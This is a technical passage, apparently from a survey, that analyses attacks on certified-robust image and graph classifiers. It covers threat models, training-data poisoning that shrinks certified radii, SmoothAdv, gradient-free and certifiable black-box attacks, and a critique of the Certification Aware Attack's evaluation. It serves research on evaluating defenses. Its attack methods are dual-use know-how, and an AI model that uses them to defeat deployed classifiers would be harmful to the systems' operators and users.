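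An operator can easily change n or α, so both pass the replacement test, but a system that returns radii reveals them. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the largest possible radius is 1.23 for n = 1,000 and 1.91 for n = 100,000. An attacker who saw many radii stop at 1.23 could guess the settings. Keeping n and α secret would also achieve little, since the attacker can choose any sample count on a private copy of the model.

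Only the random draws in the table could count as a key. They pass both tests if the operator generates new ones for every query from a sound source of randomness, but not if the operator reuses a fixed seed. A white-box attacker should therefore know everything in the table except fresh random draws. Researchers who give the attacker those draws as well are making a stronger assumption and should say so.

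### Three descriptions of the same attack

Cullen and colleagues described their attacker's access differently each time they revised *Et Tu Certifications*. The February 2023 version calls the access a subset of white-box, with knowledge of σ as the only extension. The June 2023 version lists the ability to modify the final layer and oracle access to gradients, predictions, certificates and σ. An oracle answers queries without revealing the model's weights.

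The 2024 ICML conference version separates two cases. An attacker facing a smoothed classifier knows σ and can compute derivatives through the argmax, the final step that turns the network's scores into a single label. With other certified models, the attacker has white-box access to gradients, predictions and certificates.

Whether knowing σ is part of white-box access or an extension of it is mostly a matter of wording. By NIST's definition, a white-box attacker knows the model's hyperparameters, which include σ. Knowing σ is an extension only if "white-box" refers to the base classifier alone. The ICML version adds that the attack still beats its competitors when the attacker has only an estimate of σ, so the assumption that the attacker knows σ exactly matters little.

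The reference to modifying the final layer is more serious because it could mean two things. On a private copy, the modification is a computation equivalent to differentiating through the argmax. On the deployed model, it would be write access, which "a subset of white-box" could not describe. The June list makes the private-copy reading harder to sustain, since an attacker with only an oracle has no copy to modify, and an attacker with a copy can compute gradients and predictions without an oracle. The ICML wording removes the ambiguity by describing a computation. In the experiments, Cullen and colleagues replaced the argmax with a smooth approximation, and write that the attack would also work with other ways of getting gradients.

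The ICML list for smoothed classifiers drops certificates, but the attacker loses nothing, because anyone who can estimate the label probabilities and knows σ can calculate R. Access to certificates matters more with interval bounds. An attacker who has the weights can calculate the bounds, but one who receives only gradients and predictions generally can't, so certificates would give that attacker new information.

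The ICML threat model does not mention n, α or the random draws. A reader can safely count n and α as white-box knowledge. The draws are different because an attacker who knows the noise level knows how noisy the copies will be but not which ones the operator will draw.

### Poisoning the training data

NIST's white-box attacker can read the training data, but the ability to alter it is a separate power. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) tested what an attacker with that power could do to smoothed classifiers. The attacker slightly changes the training pictures of one class and leaves their labels correct, so a person checking the data would probably notice nothing. The victim then trains a model from scratch on the altered data. The attacker aims to shrink the average certified radius of that class on clean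 test pictures, where a misclassified picture counts as a radius of zero.

This gives two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The attacker looks for the altered pictures u that minimise

average radius( θ*(u) ), where θ*(u) = the weights that result from training on the clean data and u.

Every change to u changes the trained network, so the attacker has to estimate how training would respond. The certified radius also depends on a count of votes, which has no useful gradient. Mehra and colleagues replaced the votes with the network's scores, averaged over noisy copies of the input.

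A linear classifier with a single input shows why small changes to the training data can reduce certified radii. Suppose its boundary lies halfway between the averages of two classes, and the attacker moves every training example of the left-hand class a distance ε further left. That class's average moves by ε, so the boundary moves left by ε/2. Clean test examples of that class stay where they were, so those still on the correct side are ε/2 closer to the boundary, and their certified radii shrink by the same amount.

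On neural networks, the attack reduced the target class's average certified radius by more than 30%. It worked on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and against three training methods designed to produce large radii. For the digit eight, with noise training at σ = 0.5, the average radius fell from 1.48 to 0.73. The attacker has to target the certificate. On CIFAR-10, an older kind of poisoning that aims only to cause wrong labels reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on the target class from 92.7% to 0.4%, but the accuracy of a network trained with Gaussian noise only fell from 88.8% to 88.4%.

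The poisoned model's certificates are still valid, because the theorem makes no assumption about how the base classifier was trained. But the certified radii are smaller, so the victim gets less protection than clean data would have given, and may never find out.

This attacker acts before the victim's weights exist. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's exact architecture or training method either, since Mehra and colleagues found that the poisoned data also worked on others. The poisoner may therefore know less than a white-box attacker but have more influence over the model. Access can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong, and a test against a white-box attacker gives no assurance against someone who can change the training data.

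### Whether real attackers have white-box access

Few practitioners seem to worry about an attacker who computes gradients, and the case against assuming one is fairly strong. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies, whose main worry was poisoning. They also searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might have been adversarial examples. The scammers had changed the style of the company's name or blurred, cropped or omitted its logo, none of which requires a gradient.

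Other systems are hard even to query. Facebook's spam defence has several layers, the first of which blocks automated requests, and spammers typically can't tell which layer caught them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that academics often study a model in isolation when in practice it is part of a larger pipeline. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that a real attacker has no access to the gradients of a network intrusion detector and that such systems are not meant for outsiders to query. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) allows for this objection by also considering an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one.

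Attackers can do well without gradients. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors that returned only a probability. Four teams got every page past all seven. The winners needed only 320 queries because they knew web pages well.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that defenders should spend money on stopping likely attacks, because attackers pick the cheapest method that works. An operator who raises a smoothed classifier's σ after a worrying white-box test may cause more errors on ordinary images while defending against an attack that nobody would have launched. The phishing study is a problem for certificates as well as for the people who attack them, because cropping or stretching a logo usually changes the image by far more than an ℓ2 certificate covers.

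The evidence that nobody uses gradients is weaker than the paper's title suggests. On a slide in their conference talk, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." The phishing sample also contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. A good gradient attack would make the detector confidently wrong, so the people who checked the pages would never have seen it.

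White-box access is also easier to get than the Facebook example implies. Some developers publish their models, and a survey that Apruzzese and colleagues cite found that 41% of mobile apps with machine learning did nothing to protect their models. If weights leak, the operator can't take them back and can only train new ones. An attacker with no access to the weights can train a surrogate, a substitute model for the same task, and use its gradients to make adversarial examples for the target. This often works, even when the two models have different architectures and training data. *Et Tu Certifications* concedes that releasing only labels would make an attack much harder but would not stop a determined attacker from building a surrogate.

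The best reason to assume a white-box attacker is to measure worst-case behaviour, which Carlini and colleagues describe as one use of attacks in research. This reason holds however common such attackers are. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search might find it quickly. Certified models need this kind of measurement because a certificate gives only a lower bound on r*, the distance to the nearest label change, while a successful attack gives an upper bound. If a weak attacker finds nothing until five times the certified radius, we can't tell whether the certificate is very loose or the attack is very bad.

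Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may assume perfect knowledge. They object mainly, and rightly, to companies treating the results as a list of priorities. A white-box success rate shows what a search with full information can find, but an operator needs other evidence to estimate how often attacks will happen. For judging a certificate, though, withholding information from the attacker only makes the measurement worse. Smoothing makes this problem more severe, because random answers disrupt attacks that rely on queries. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that randomized models were the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks failed. A smoothed classifier could therefore look robust in a black-box test only because the noise interfered with the search.

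## Access to gradients

A white-box attacker can compute gradients from the weights, but a smoothed classifier's label depends on a count of votes, which has no useful gradient. Suppose the base classifier labels 80 of 100 noisy copies of a picture "cat". If the attacker changes the picture by a minute amount and keeps the noise the same, almost certainly none of the 100 labels changes, so the derivative of the count is zero. A larger change can push one copy across a decision boundary and reduce the count to 79, but the attacker can't use a zero derivative to find that change.

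The ideal smoothed classifier's probabilities change smoothly with the image, so they have a gradient, but the attacker can only estimate it from a limited number of noisy copies. Having the weights helps because the attacker can then see what the network calculates just before it picks a label. The softmax layer turns the network's scores into probabilities, and the argmax then keeps only the label with the largest one. Noisy copies with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for "cat" each cast one vote for "cat", but the softmax probabilities show that the first is much closer to changing label.

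### SmoothAdv

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, built an attack called SmoothAdv on these probabilities. Let F_y(x) be the softmax probability of the correct label y. Within a distance ε of the original picture, the attacker looks for the x′ that maximises

−log( average of F_y(x′ + noise) ), with noise ~ N(0, σ²I).

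The attack runs for T steps and uses m noisy copies in each, where m is the attack sample count:

1. Draw m samples of Gaussian noise and add each to the current picture x′.
2. Run the m copies through the base classifier and record the softmax probability of the correct label for each.
3. Average the m probabilities and take the negative logarithm.
4. Compute the gradient of that number with respect to the pixels of x′, and take a PGD step of size 2ε/T.

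The final picture then goes to PREDICT, which counts real votes. This check is needed because averaged probabilities and votes can disagree. If three copies give the correct label probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.05, the average is only 0.36, but with two possible labels the correct one still wins two votes to one. Salman and colleagues found that the pictures SmoothAdv produces usually also work against the vote. They also describe how to narrow the gap by multiplying the scores by a number β before the softmax. As β grows, the softmax output approaches an actual vote, but the function becomes harder to optimise. They used β = 1, which is the network's own softmax, and left open whether a larger value would make the attack stronger.

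### The order of the logarithm and the average

Minimising the average probability has the same solution as maximising its negative logarithm, so the logarithm alone changes little. The important choice is to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018 to make adversarial examples that survive random changes to the input, instead computes a loss for each randomly changed input and then averages the losses. Cohen and colleagues also averaged the losses in their early attack on smoothing.

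Two noisy copies are enough to show the difference. Assume there are two labels, and compare two perturbations that the attacker might choose:

| Perturbation | Correct label's probability, copy 1 | Copy 2 | Negative log of the average | Average of the negative logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 2.36 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

SmoothAdv ranks B above A, while averaging the losses ranks A far above B. B is the better attack because the network misclassifies both copies under B but only one under A. A's average loss is high only because the network is extremely wrong about that copy, which still counts as a single vote.

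The gradients differ in the same way. With two labels, the average loss has a gradient with respect to each copy's score that is proportional in size to 1 − F_y, so in A it is about ten times as large for the copy that is already misclassified as for the other. For SmoothAdv, the gradient is proportional in size to F_y(1 − F_y), which is largest when F_y is 1/2 and almost zero when F_y is close to 0 or 1.

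Salman and colleagues describe using the average loss as searching for an adversarial example of the base classifier that remains adversarial under noise. They call the distinction crucial in practice, but they did not test the two orders side by side. Their evidence is the weak result that Cohen and colleagues got with the average loss. *Et Tu Certifications* also calls expectation over transformation numerically inefficient because it attacks each noisy copy separately. But both methods need m passes through the network per step, so any inefficiency comes from how they use the copies.

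For spoofed certificates, the average loss may even be the better choice. The Shadow Attack lowers the average loss for a chosen wrong label, and this loss is highest on the noisy copies that the network doesn't yet give that label. The attack therefore concentrates on those copies, which helps because the attacker needs nearly all copies to get the wrong label.

### The attack sample count

Salman and colleagues tested SmoothAdv on the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, using 20 steps and m = 1, 4, 8, 16, 64 or 128 copies per step. With one copy, SmoothAdv did worse than ordinary PGD on the base classifier, an attack that ignores the smoothing. SmoothAdv became stronger as m grew, and the classifiers' accuracy under attack moved closer to their certified accuracy. Beyond 128 copies, they saw no noticeable improvement.

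A small m weakens the attack by making the gradient estimate noisy and biased. It is noisy because the gradient varies between copies, and a few copies may be unrepresentative. This random error shrinks with the square root of m, so 128 copies reduce it by a factor of about 11. The estimate is biased because the logarithm of a small sample's average tends to differ from the logarithm of the true average. Suppose half of all noisy copies give the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The true average is 0.5, and its negative logarithm is 0.69. The estimate of this value averages 1.20 with one copy and 0.95 with two, and approaches 0.69 as m grows. With one copy, SmoothAdv becomes the average-loss attack, because there is nothing to average before taking the logarithm.

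These errors are in the attacker's calculation, but in a published result they can look like a property of the defence. A classifier's accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, so a failed attack with four copies per step can make the classifier look more robust than it is. A larger σ could make the problem worse, because the copies vary more and the attacker generally needs more of them. If m is fixed at a low value, the noisiest classifier could look the most robust for that reason alone.

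A strong attack, by contrast, can help show that one classifier is more robust than another. Salman and colleagues also used SmoothAdv for adversarial training, in which the network learns from the adversarial examples found against it. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 43% to 58%. The new classifiers' certified accuracies, which are guaranteed minimums, were higher than the older classifiers' accuracies under an attack with m = 128, which are upper limits on their robust accuracy. The improvement therefore could not have come only from certificates that were easier to prove. An attack with m = 1 would have given higher upper limits for the older classifiers and might have hidden the improvement.

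Training needs far fewer copies than testing. Salman and colleagues trained with one to eight copies on CIFAR-10 and only one on ImageNet. *Et Tu Certifications* describes their work as a training method that used a few copies, but overlooks their attacks on finished classifiers, which used up to 128 copies.

The value 128 comes from one kind of network on small pictures. Cohen and colleagues used 1,000 copies per step on ImageNet, and the Shadow Attack used 400. The only drawback of a larger m is the extra computing time. With 128 copies, 20 steps take 2,560 gradient computations per picture. A researcher can therefore keep doubling m until the success rate stops rising, and report that value of m.

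### The Gumbel-softmax substitute

The attacks in *Et Tu Certifications* replace the argmax with a Gumbel-softmax. If π_i is the network's probability for label i, the replacement returns

y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ),

where each g_i is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, and the temperature τ controls how decisive the output is. As τ approaches zero, one label's output approaches 1 and the others approach 0, as in a vote. The output still has a derivative at any temperature above zero, so the attacker can calculate a gradient through it.

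Without the random numbers, this would be the sharpened softmax that Salman and colleagues considered, with β = 1/τ. For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a temperature of 0.1, it would give the first label 0.98, close to a full vote. Adding the random numbers makes the first label win only about 60% of the time, so at low temperatures its average over many draws is close to 0.6, the ordinary softmax probability. The Gumbel version approximates drawing a label at random from the network's probabilities, and an attack that averages over many such draws targets nearly the same quantity as SmoothAdv.

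Cullen and colleagues then attack the smoothed classifier's estimated label probabilities by reducing the gap between the two most likely labels. They stress that their method does not need the Gumbel-softmax. Some smoothed classifiers already end in a softmax. For the rest, Cullen and colleagues list other ways to get a gradient: estimating it from random samples, training a surrogate, or transferring adversarial examples from another model. They used the Gumbel-softmax throughout so that differences between workarounds would not affect the comparison of attacks.

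That is a sensible design, and the argument holds for the softmax, since SmoothAdv works with one. It's less convincing for the other options. An attack can still work with a poor gradient estimate but find fewer or larger perturbations, so the paper's success rates apply to an attacker with good gradients.

### Estimating a gradient from outputs alone

Salman and colleagues tried one of these options. A result called Stein's lemma gives the gradient of the averaged probability without differentiating the network:

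gradient = average of (δ/σ²) · F_y(x′ + δ), with δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

The attacker adds noise samples δ to the input and weights each sample by F_y, the probability that the base classifier gives the correct label. The weighted average points towards noise that favours the correct label, so the attacker moves the input in the opposite direction. This gradient estimate is unbiased even when F_y is just a vote of 0 or 1, so the attacker needs only labels from the base classifier.

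In practice the attack was quite weak, which Salman and colleagues attribute to high variance. A rough calculation supports them. Their proof of the smoothing theorem implies that the true gradient is never longer than 0.4/σ. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so each noisy copy that is labelled correctly contributes a vector about 55/σ long. When the correct label has half the votes, the attacker needs nearly 10,000 copies per step to shrink the random error to the length of the true gradient, even if that gradient is as long as possible. With 128 copies, most of each step is therefore noise. ImageNet requires about 49 times as many copies as CIFAR-10.

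### An attack with a guaranteed success rate

*Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) takes a different approach to label-only access. The attacker looks for a cloud of noisy pictures, centred on x′, of which the model mislabels at least a share p. The method resembles CERTIFY with the roles reversed. The attacker submits a batch of noisy copies of x′, counts the wrong labels, and uses the Clopper–Pearson method to compute a lower bound on the share mislabelled. If the bound is at least p, any new picture drawn from the cloud will fool the model with probability at least p, and the attacker does not need another query to check it.

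The first cloud is often far from the original picture, so the attacker moves its centre closer. When the noise is Gaussian, the success rate stays above p for any shift no longer than

σ( Φ⁻¹(p_adv) − Φ⁻¹(p) ),

where σ is the attacker's own noise level and p_adv is the lower bound from the queries. With σ = 0.25, a bound of 0.99 and a target of 0.90, the centre can safely move 0.26. The attacker then queries again and repeats the move until the bound has fallen to p.

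Against an ImageNet network that added a little random noise to its inputs, one version of the attack reduced accuracy from 67.0% to 1.7% with an average of 154 queries per picture. The guaranteed success rate was only 10% in this test, and the attacker could keep sampling until a picture fooled the network.

Hong and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with Gaussian noise for randomized smoothing. They required a success rate of 90%, used noise of σ = 0.25 for the attack, and submitted 1,000 noisy copies in each batch:

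| Noise level in the classifier's training | Pictures with a guaranteed attack | Batches of queries | Distance from original to cloud centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 14 | 2.3 |
| 0.12 | 88.4% | 24 | 6.7 |
| 0.25 | 87.2% | 34 | 11.8 |
| 0.50 | 90.6% | 30 | 10.1 |

Noise training roughly doubled the number of queries, to between 24,000 and 34,000 per picture, but barely reduced the success rate. It mainly affected the distance between the adversarial examples and the original pictures. Hong and colleagues conclude that randomized smoothing with σ = 0.25 could have a certified accuracy of at most 12.8%, because their attack is guaranteed to work on the other 87.2%. This doesn't follow, because they did not run the certification, and an adversarial example at a distance of 11.8 doesn't contradict a certificate with a smaller radius. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, CERTIFY can't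 return a radius above about 0.95.

When the attacker and the defender use the same noise level, the correct label gets at most 10% of the votes at the centre of the cloud, so the ideal smoothed classifier doesn't choose it there. The attack has therefore found an adversarial example for the ideal classifier, but the perturbation is very large. A distance of 11.8 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 54 steps out of 255, which anyone would notice.

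Attackers with gradients find much shorter perturbations. In *Et Tu Certifications*, ordinary PGD with the Gumbel-softmax changed the label of 92% of CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5, with a median perturbation length of 0.92. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and Hong's attacker has the harder task of fooling the model on a whole cloud of inputs. But to a researcher who had only the label-only result, the certificates would look at least ten times too cautious.

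### Evolutionary search on graphs

Gradients are less useful when the attacker can't make small changes. Graph neural networks label the nodes of a network, for example by assigning topics to scientific papers linked by citations, and the attacker adds or removes links. A link is either present or absent, but a gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change to one link at a time. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) found many cases in which the gradient predicted the wrong direction, or in which changing two links together had the opposite effect from changing each alone.

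EvA starts with a population of random sets of links to change. It runs the model on each altered graph, keeps the sets that do the most damage, combines parts of them into new sets, and makes some random changes. By default, it tests 1,024 sets in each of 500 rounds, or about half a million altered graphs. On CoraML, a network of 2,810 papers, an ordinary graph network had 81% accuracy. When the attacker could change a number of links equal to 5% of those attached to the target papers, EvA reduced accuracy to 53%, while PRBCD, the best earlier gradient attack, reduced it to 66%. PRBCD was better only at changing the label of a single paper by changing a single link.

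EvA can also attack certificates directly. Smoothing for graphs adds and removes links at random instead of adding Gaussian noise, and a node gets a certificate if its top label's share of the votes exceeds a threshold. The number of certified nodes has no gradient, but EvA's search uses only its value. To save time, Akhondzadeh and colleagues cut the population to about a tenth and reused the same noisy graphs, redrawing only the links that the attack had changed. With the same 5% budget, certified accuracy fell below that of a simple network that ignores links. The smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would not have detected the attack.

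A researcher testing a certified model can run a search like EvA alongside a gradient attack, and should when inputs are discrete or the gradient looks unreliable. EvA needs many passes through the model, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues concede may be unrealistic for some attackers.

### When gradient access is a reasonable default

It makes no sense to assume that the attacker lacks gradients if the weights are public. Salman and colleagues put their trained classifiers online, for example, and anyone who downloads one can run SmoothAdv on it with as many noisy copies of the input as they like.

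An attacker with only an interface is in a much weaker position than even the gradient-free results suggest. Stein's formula, Hong's attack on noise-trained classifiers and EvA's attack on certificates all use the base classifier's answers to noisy inputs that the attacker chose. A deployed smoothed classifier adds its own noise to each input and returns only the outcome of the vote. Queries are also slow. If PREDICT took 0.15 seconds, as it did for Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet with 100 noisy copies, 34,000 queries would take 85 minutes for one picture. An operator could make that impractical by limiting queries, so a gradient attack's success rate poorly predicts how well such an attacker would do.

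A surrogate model can partly replace access to the target's gradients. One version of Hong's attack chooses its starting point using gradients from a network trained on ImageNet, even when the target is a CIFAR-10 classifier with different labels. Against an undefended classifier, this version needed about 4 batches of queries, compared with 68 from a random start. A binary search with no surrogate needed 10, so most of the saving did not depend on the surrogate's gradients. When Hong and colleagues used the target's own gradients, however, the share of pictures with a guaranteed attack rose from 92.5% to 100%.

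It is less clear how well a surrogate works against a smoothed classifier, and *Et Tu Certifications* leaves open how much protection an operator would gain by releasing only labels. Gradient access is still the right default for testing a certificate, because the location of the nearest label change doesn't depend on the attacker.

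## Access to certificates

An attacker who knows σ can work out the vote behind a certificate from its radius. Rearranging R = σΦ⁻¹(pA) gives

pA = Φ(R/σ),

so a radius of 0.64 at σ = 0.5 means that CERTIFY's lower bound on pA was Φ(1.28), or 0.90. If the attacker also knows the sample count and the error rate, only one vote count fits that bound, about 90,300 out of 100,000.

A white-box attacker gains nothing from being told the radius, because they can run CERTIFY on their own copy of the model. An attacker who can only send queries gains much more. A label-only interface returns "cat" until the picture crosses a boundary, so the attacker can't tell whether a small change helped. If the interface also returns radii, the attacker might see a change reduce the radius from 0.64 to 0.60, which means the bound on pA has fallen from 0.90 to 0.88. They can then keep that change and try another.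 Adding radii to a label-only interface in effect turns it into one that returns scores.

These scores contain sampling noise, so their value to the attacker depends on how many copies CERTIFY draws. Suppose the attacker moves a CIFAR-10 picture 0.5 in a random direction, then 0.5 in the opposite direction, and compares the two radii. The radius can't change by more than the distance moved, and in a random direction among 3,072 pixel values it changes far less, so the two radii would typically differ by 0.02 at most. With 100,000 copies and the values above, sampling noise changes the difference by about 0.004, so the attacker can usually tell which direction is better. With 1,000 copies the noise is about 0.04, which is too large for the attacker to tell. Accurate radii are also slow to produce. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for an ImageNet picture, and at that rate 1,000 radii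 would take more than 30 hours.

Certificates computed without sampling have no sampling noise. Anyone who knows the Lipschitz constant K can calculate the score's exact margin from a Lipschitz radius. Interval bounds checked at a single ε reveal only whether the model certifies the input at that distance.

### The Certification Aware Attack

If a picture has a certified radius of 0.64, no step shorter than 0.64 can change its label, so an attacker has no reason to try one. The Certification Aware Attack in *Et Tu Certifications* uses this fact to choose the length of each step. While the picture still has its original label, the attack computes

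xᵢ₊₁ = Π( xᵢ − ρ(1 + δ) · ∇G/‖∇G‖ ).

G is the gap between the estimated probabilities of the two most likely labels, so moving against its gradient brings the vote closer to a tie. Π moves any invalid pixel values back into range. In the simplest version, ρ is the certified radius at xᵢ, and δ is a small margin, such as 0.05, that makes the step slightly longer than the radius. A step of that length may still fail to change the label, so the attack then takes another step from the new point. The full version also tracks the regions certified around earlier pictures and uses a binary search to find the shortest step that leaves all of them.

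Once the label has changed, the attack heads straight back towards the original picture x₀:

xᵢ₊₁ = Π( xᵢ + ρ(1 − δ) · (x₀ − xᵢ)/‖x₀ − xᵢ‖ ).

Now ρ is the radius certified for the wrong label. A step slightly shorter than that radius can't restore the right label, so each step gives a smaller perturbation that still works. Because the attack keeps the first wrong label it finds, it can miss a nearer adversarial example with a different label. If the vote is too close for a certificate, the radius is zero and the attack takes the shortest step its settings allow.

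A linear classifier whose boundary is 1.0 from the input illustrates both phases. Its certified radius equals the distance to the boundary, so with δ = 0.05 the first step is 1.05 long and ends 0.05 past the boundary. The wrong label has a certified radius of 0.05 there, and the attack moves back 95% of that, or 0.0475, to a distance of 1.0025 from the input. An attack with a fixed step of 0.1 would need eleven steps to cross the boundary and would stop at 1.1, leaving a perturbation 10% longer than necessary, compared with 0.25% for the attack that uses certificates.

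A neural network's certified radius is usually shorter than the distance to the nearest label change, so the first phase takes more steps than in the example. The example also assumes exact probabilities. At σ = 0.5 and an error rate of 0.005, CERTIFY would need roughly 400,000 noisy copies to distinguish the vote at 1.0025 from a tie, so in practice the second phase ends a little further out.

### Results against other attacks

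Cullen and colleagues compared their Certification Aware Attack (CAA) with PGD and three other methods on smoothed classifiers. For each of the leading attacks, they tried a range of settings and chose the one that came closest to the certified radius while succeeding on at least 90% of images, or the one with the highest success rate if none reached 90%. Their version of PGD takes steps of a fixed length and has no limit on the total distance. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and MACER is a training method that rewards large certified radii.

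| Pictures | σ | Success, CAA | Success, PGD | Median size, CAA | Median size, PGD | Size ÷ certified radius, CAA | Size ÷ certified radius, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 | 1.82 | 1.96 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% | 99% | 2.23 | 2.62 | 1.90 | 2.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.56 | 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 1.26 | 1.46 | 1.56 | 1.77 |
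| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 | 2.27 | 3.11 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 1.43 | 3.42 | 2.57 | 2.88 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 0.83 | 1.03 | 24 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 0.5 | 77% | 95% | 1.09 | 1.73 | 30 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 1.0 | 59% | 98% | 1.38 | 2.86 | 128 | 33 |

On CIFAR-10 with ordinary noise training, the two attacks succeeded about equally often, but the Certification Aware Attack's median perturbation was 10% to 14% smaller. At σ = 0.5, it found the smallest perturbation of all the attacks on 87% of pictures, compared with 4% for PGD. The abstract of *Et Tu Certifications* reports that, overall, the attack found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%.

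The attack was also faster than PGD. At σ = 0.5, it took 4.5 seconds per image on ImageNet, compared with 51 for PGD, and 0.5 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.2. These times include certification. But on ImageNet it failed far more often than PGD. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the range of settings they tried was unsuitable for such large images, and that allowing longer steps would raise the success rate.

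The other attacks did worse. DeepFool, which estimates the distance to the boundary by treating the network as locally linear, was usually the fastest, but its median perturbation on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 was 2.44. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, had a median of 4.00. The Carlini–Wagner attack explicitly minimises the length of the perturbation, yet its median on ImageNet was 33, about 16 times PGD's. This suggests that something in the set-up didn't suit it, so beating it is little evidence that another attack is strong.

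Cullen and colleagues also attacked a small MNIST network with certificates from interval bounds, and again their attack did better than PGD. They call this test limited because they did not fully explore the settings of either attack or try the other attacks. They still conclude that attackers who use certificates have an information advantage, whatever the certification method.

### Whether the certificates caused the gain

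In the experiments on smoothed classifiers, Cullen and colleagues ran every attack against the estimated label probabilities, and anyone who has those and knows σ can calculate the radius. The results therefore compare two ways of using the same information, rather than an attacker who has certificates with one who lacks them. The attacks also follow gradients of different quantities, a loss for PGD and the gap between the top two labels for the Certification Aware Attack. With two labels these gradients point along the same line, but with ImageNet's 1,000 they can differ.

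On CIFAR-10, PGD's overshoot could explain the whole gain. An attack with a fixed step of 0.18 passes the boundary by 0.09 on average, which equals the difference between 0.92 and 0.83. Cullen and colleagues tried PGD step lengths from 0.004 to 0.78. Removing an overshoot would also explain how an attack could do better on nearly nine in ten images by such a small amount.

An attacker can remove this overshoot using only labels. In the linear example, the fixed-step attack stopped at a distance of 1.1. The attacker can test the point halfway back to the original, keep whichever half of the line contains the change of label, and repeat. Eight labels reduce the distance to 1.0012, which is closer than the Certification Aware Attack got with one step back. Cullen and colleagues describe no baseline that uses this kind of search. Until someone runs PGD with such a search, their results can't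 show that the second phase needs certificates.

The first phase may not depend much on certificates either. The maximum step length influenced success and size more than any other setting, and Cullen and colleagues tried 0.08, 0.16, 0.39 and 1.0. Judging by the table, a typical certified radius on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 was about 0.5. With any of the three lower limits, the first step on a typical image would therefore have had the maximum length, whatever the exact radius.

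#### Guessing the noise level

Cullen and colleagues also tested an attacker who sees the label probabilities but has to guess σ. When σ was 1.0, overestimating it by 50% sometimes made the perturbations smaller. This is odd if the attack relies on the guarantee, because overestimating σ gives a radius too large for the guarantee to hold.

An overestimated certified radius may still be useful to an attack if the attack mainly needs a rough idea of distance. The perturbations on CIFAR-10 were typically 1.56 times the certified radius, so a radius 50% too long is close to the distance the attacker has to cover. On the linear boundary, where the true radius is already the right distance, the overestimate hurts at first but the attack corrects itself. Using only the current radius for each step, it moves to 1.58, then 0.76, 1.14, 0.94 and 1.03. The attacker checks the label after each step and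 keeps the last image that worked.

An operator who releases label probabilities but hides σ gains little protection, because researchers mostly use a few round values for it and an attacker can try them all.

#### Different pictures and unequal tuning

The large gains on ImageNet are harder to interpret, because each median covers only the pictures on which that attack succeeded. If two attacks found perturbations of the same length on every picture where both succeeded, but one failed on the hardest 37% of pictures and the other on the hardest 18%, the first attack's median would come from a picture about 32% of the way up the difficulty ranking and the second's from one 41% of the way up. The first attack would look better although it never found a smaller perturbation for the same picture.

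Cullen and colleagues divide each perturbation by the picture's certified radius, which partly corrects for the attacks succeeding on different pictures. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, the Certification Aware Attack's median perturbation was 58% smaller than PGD's, but only 11% smaller relative to the certified radius. At σ = 0.5, the advantage shrinks from 44% to 27%. The correction makes little difference on CIFAR-10, where both attacks succeeded on nearly the same share of pictures. Much of the apparent gain on ImageNet therefore probably comes from which pictures each attack succeeded on.

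Tuning was also unequal. Cullen and colleagues chose the settings of their own Certification Aware Attack on 500 pictures, but could manage only 50 for PGD and Carlini–Wagner on ImageNet. With 50 pictures, a setting that truly succeeds 90% of the time can easily score 86% or 94%, so the choice was partly luck. They also tried up to 60 combinations of the Certification Aware Attack's three settings, compared with ten step lengths for PGD.

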